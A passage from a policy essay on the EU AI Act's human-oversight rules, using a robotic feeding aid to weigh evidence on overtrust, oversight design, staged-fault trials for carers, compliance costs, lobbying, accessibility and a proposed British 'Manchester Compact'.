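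Unlike the previous two studies, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) tested a machine that moves. Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, although half had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. People under pressure may therefore defer to a robot even when they have recently seen it fail, which casts doubt on a rule that relies on awareness.

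Other evidence suggests that people can improve on an AI's results when they have the right role. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But where people were already better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved the result. A resident being fed knows whether they want another bite more reliably than a camera can detect it, so they are well placed to overrule the robot on that. A carer is much less able to judge whether the software has correctly measured the distance to the resident's mouth. This supports giving residents their own override, which the Act allows but does not require.

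### Regulating the design as well as the person

The best reply to Green is that Article 14 is addressed mainly to the manufacturer. It requires a machine that people can oversee, and design affects how well they do it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. Some designs made people think before relying on the advice, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a company that judged its interface by customer satisfaction might well choose a worse one.

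Design can also reduce reliance on the overseer. Calvert describes "boxed autonomy", an idea from the debate on weapons, in which people confine a system to limits set beforehand. The feeding robot ADA's force limit works this way, whether or not anyone is watching. Uber's test car in Tempe had too few such limits.

This answers only part of the criticism. Article 14 requires the provider to enable oversight, and a maker could install a clear screen and a good button without ever finding out whether carers use them in time. Green's demand for evidence would fill that gap at modest cost. A maker could stage faults during practice meals, with a rubber dummy in the chair, and count how many the carers stopped. If carers really caught only 90 percent of faults, they would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching 29 in a row:

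0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If carers caught all 29 staged faults in a trial, that would be fairly good evidence that they catch more than nine in ten, at least when they know they are being tested. The forthcoming standard on oversight could require such a trial. Without one, a notified body can check that the stop button works but has little basis for judging how reliably carers would notice a fault and press it.

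### Do the rules slow down assistive robots?

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to any product, so their enforcement cannot have kept a robot off the European market. They could still have discouraged companies that expected them, and industry has complained. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. The law firm Hogan Lovells argued in *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* that complying with both the AI Act and medical device law would be complex and would delay products.

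These arguments persuaded some lawmakers. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) included a change to the AI Act's list of product laws that would have removed most of the Act's direct force over medical devices. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament backed this change by a large majority in March 2026. But according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, Parliament and the Council agreed in May to keep medical devices fully within the Act and apply the lighter treatment only to machinery.

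Lobbying shows what companies want, and a law firm's forecast is a prediction. There is stronger evidence of delay from other causes. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that the EU has extended the transition to its current medical device rules several times because notified bodies could not keep up. That bottleneck is unrelated to human oversight, although the AI Act will make it worse if the same bodies must check more without hiring more people. According to the omnibus, compliance has been more burdensome than expected because standards and national arrangements were late.

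The Commission estimated the cost when it proposed the Act in 2021. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected the provider to pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Spread over 100 feeding robots, that would be €90 to €145 each. The deployer's cost was larger, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time people spend on oversight, which is roughly the purchase price of an Obi.

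These figures are forecasts for AI systems in general. A carer who would have fed the resident anyway adds no new cost by watching the robot do it, but the robot then saves no labour either. A duty of oversight is therefore most likely to slow adoption where the buyer hopes to do without the carer. It should matter much less to someone who wants the robot so they can decide on each bite themselves and is happy to have a carer nearby.

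Unlike manufacturers, the European Disability Forum, which represents many disabled people's organisations, pressed for binding accessibility requirements while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must now follow EU accessibility law, which should help disabled people use the controls. This fits with the position of the blind Americans who oppose a compulsory monitor in driverless taxis, because an accessible stop button gives the disabled person more control, while a monitor would give some of it to someone else. The accessibility requirement doesn't cover Class I robots either, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

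### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

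The proposal is a statement of principle, prompted mainly by the fear that AI will soon improve itself without human direction. Countries that would never adopt the EU's rules could still adopt it, and governments can agree on a principle much faster than on a technical standard. But a manufacturer could not use it to design a feeding robot. The EU has spent more than two years since the AI Act came into force working out which machines need an overseer and how to tell whether the overseer can do the job. Any country that turned the compact into law would have to answer the same questions.
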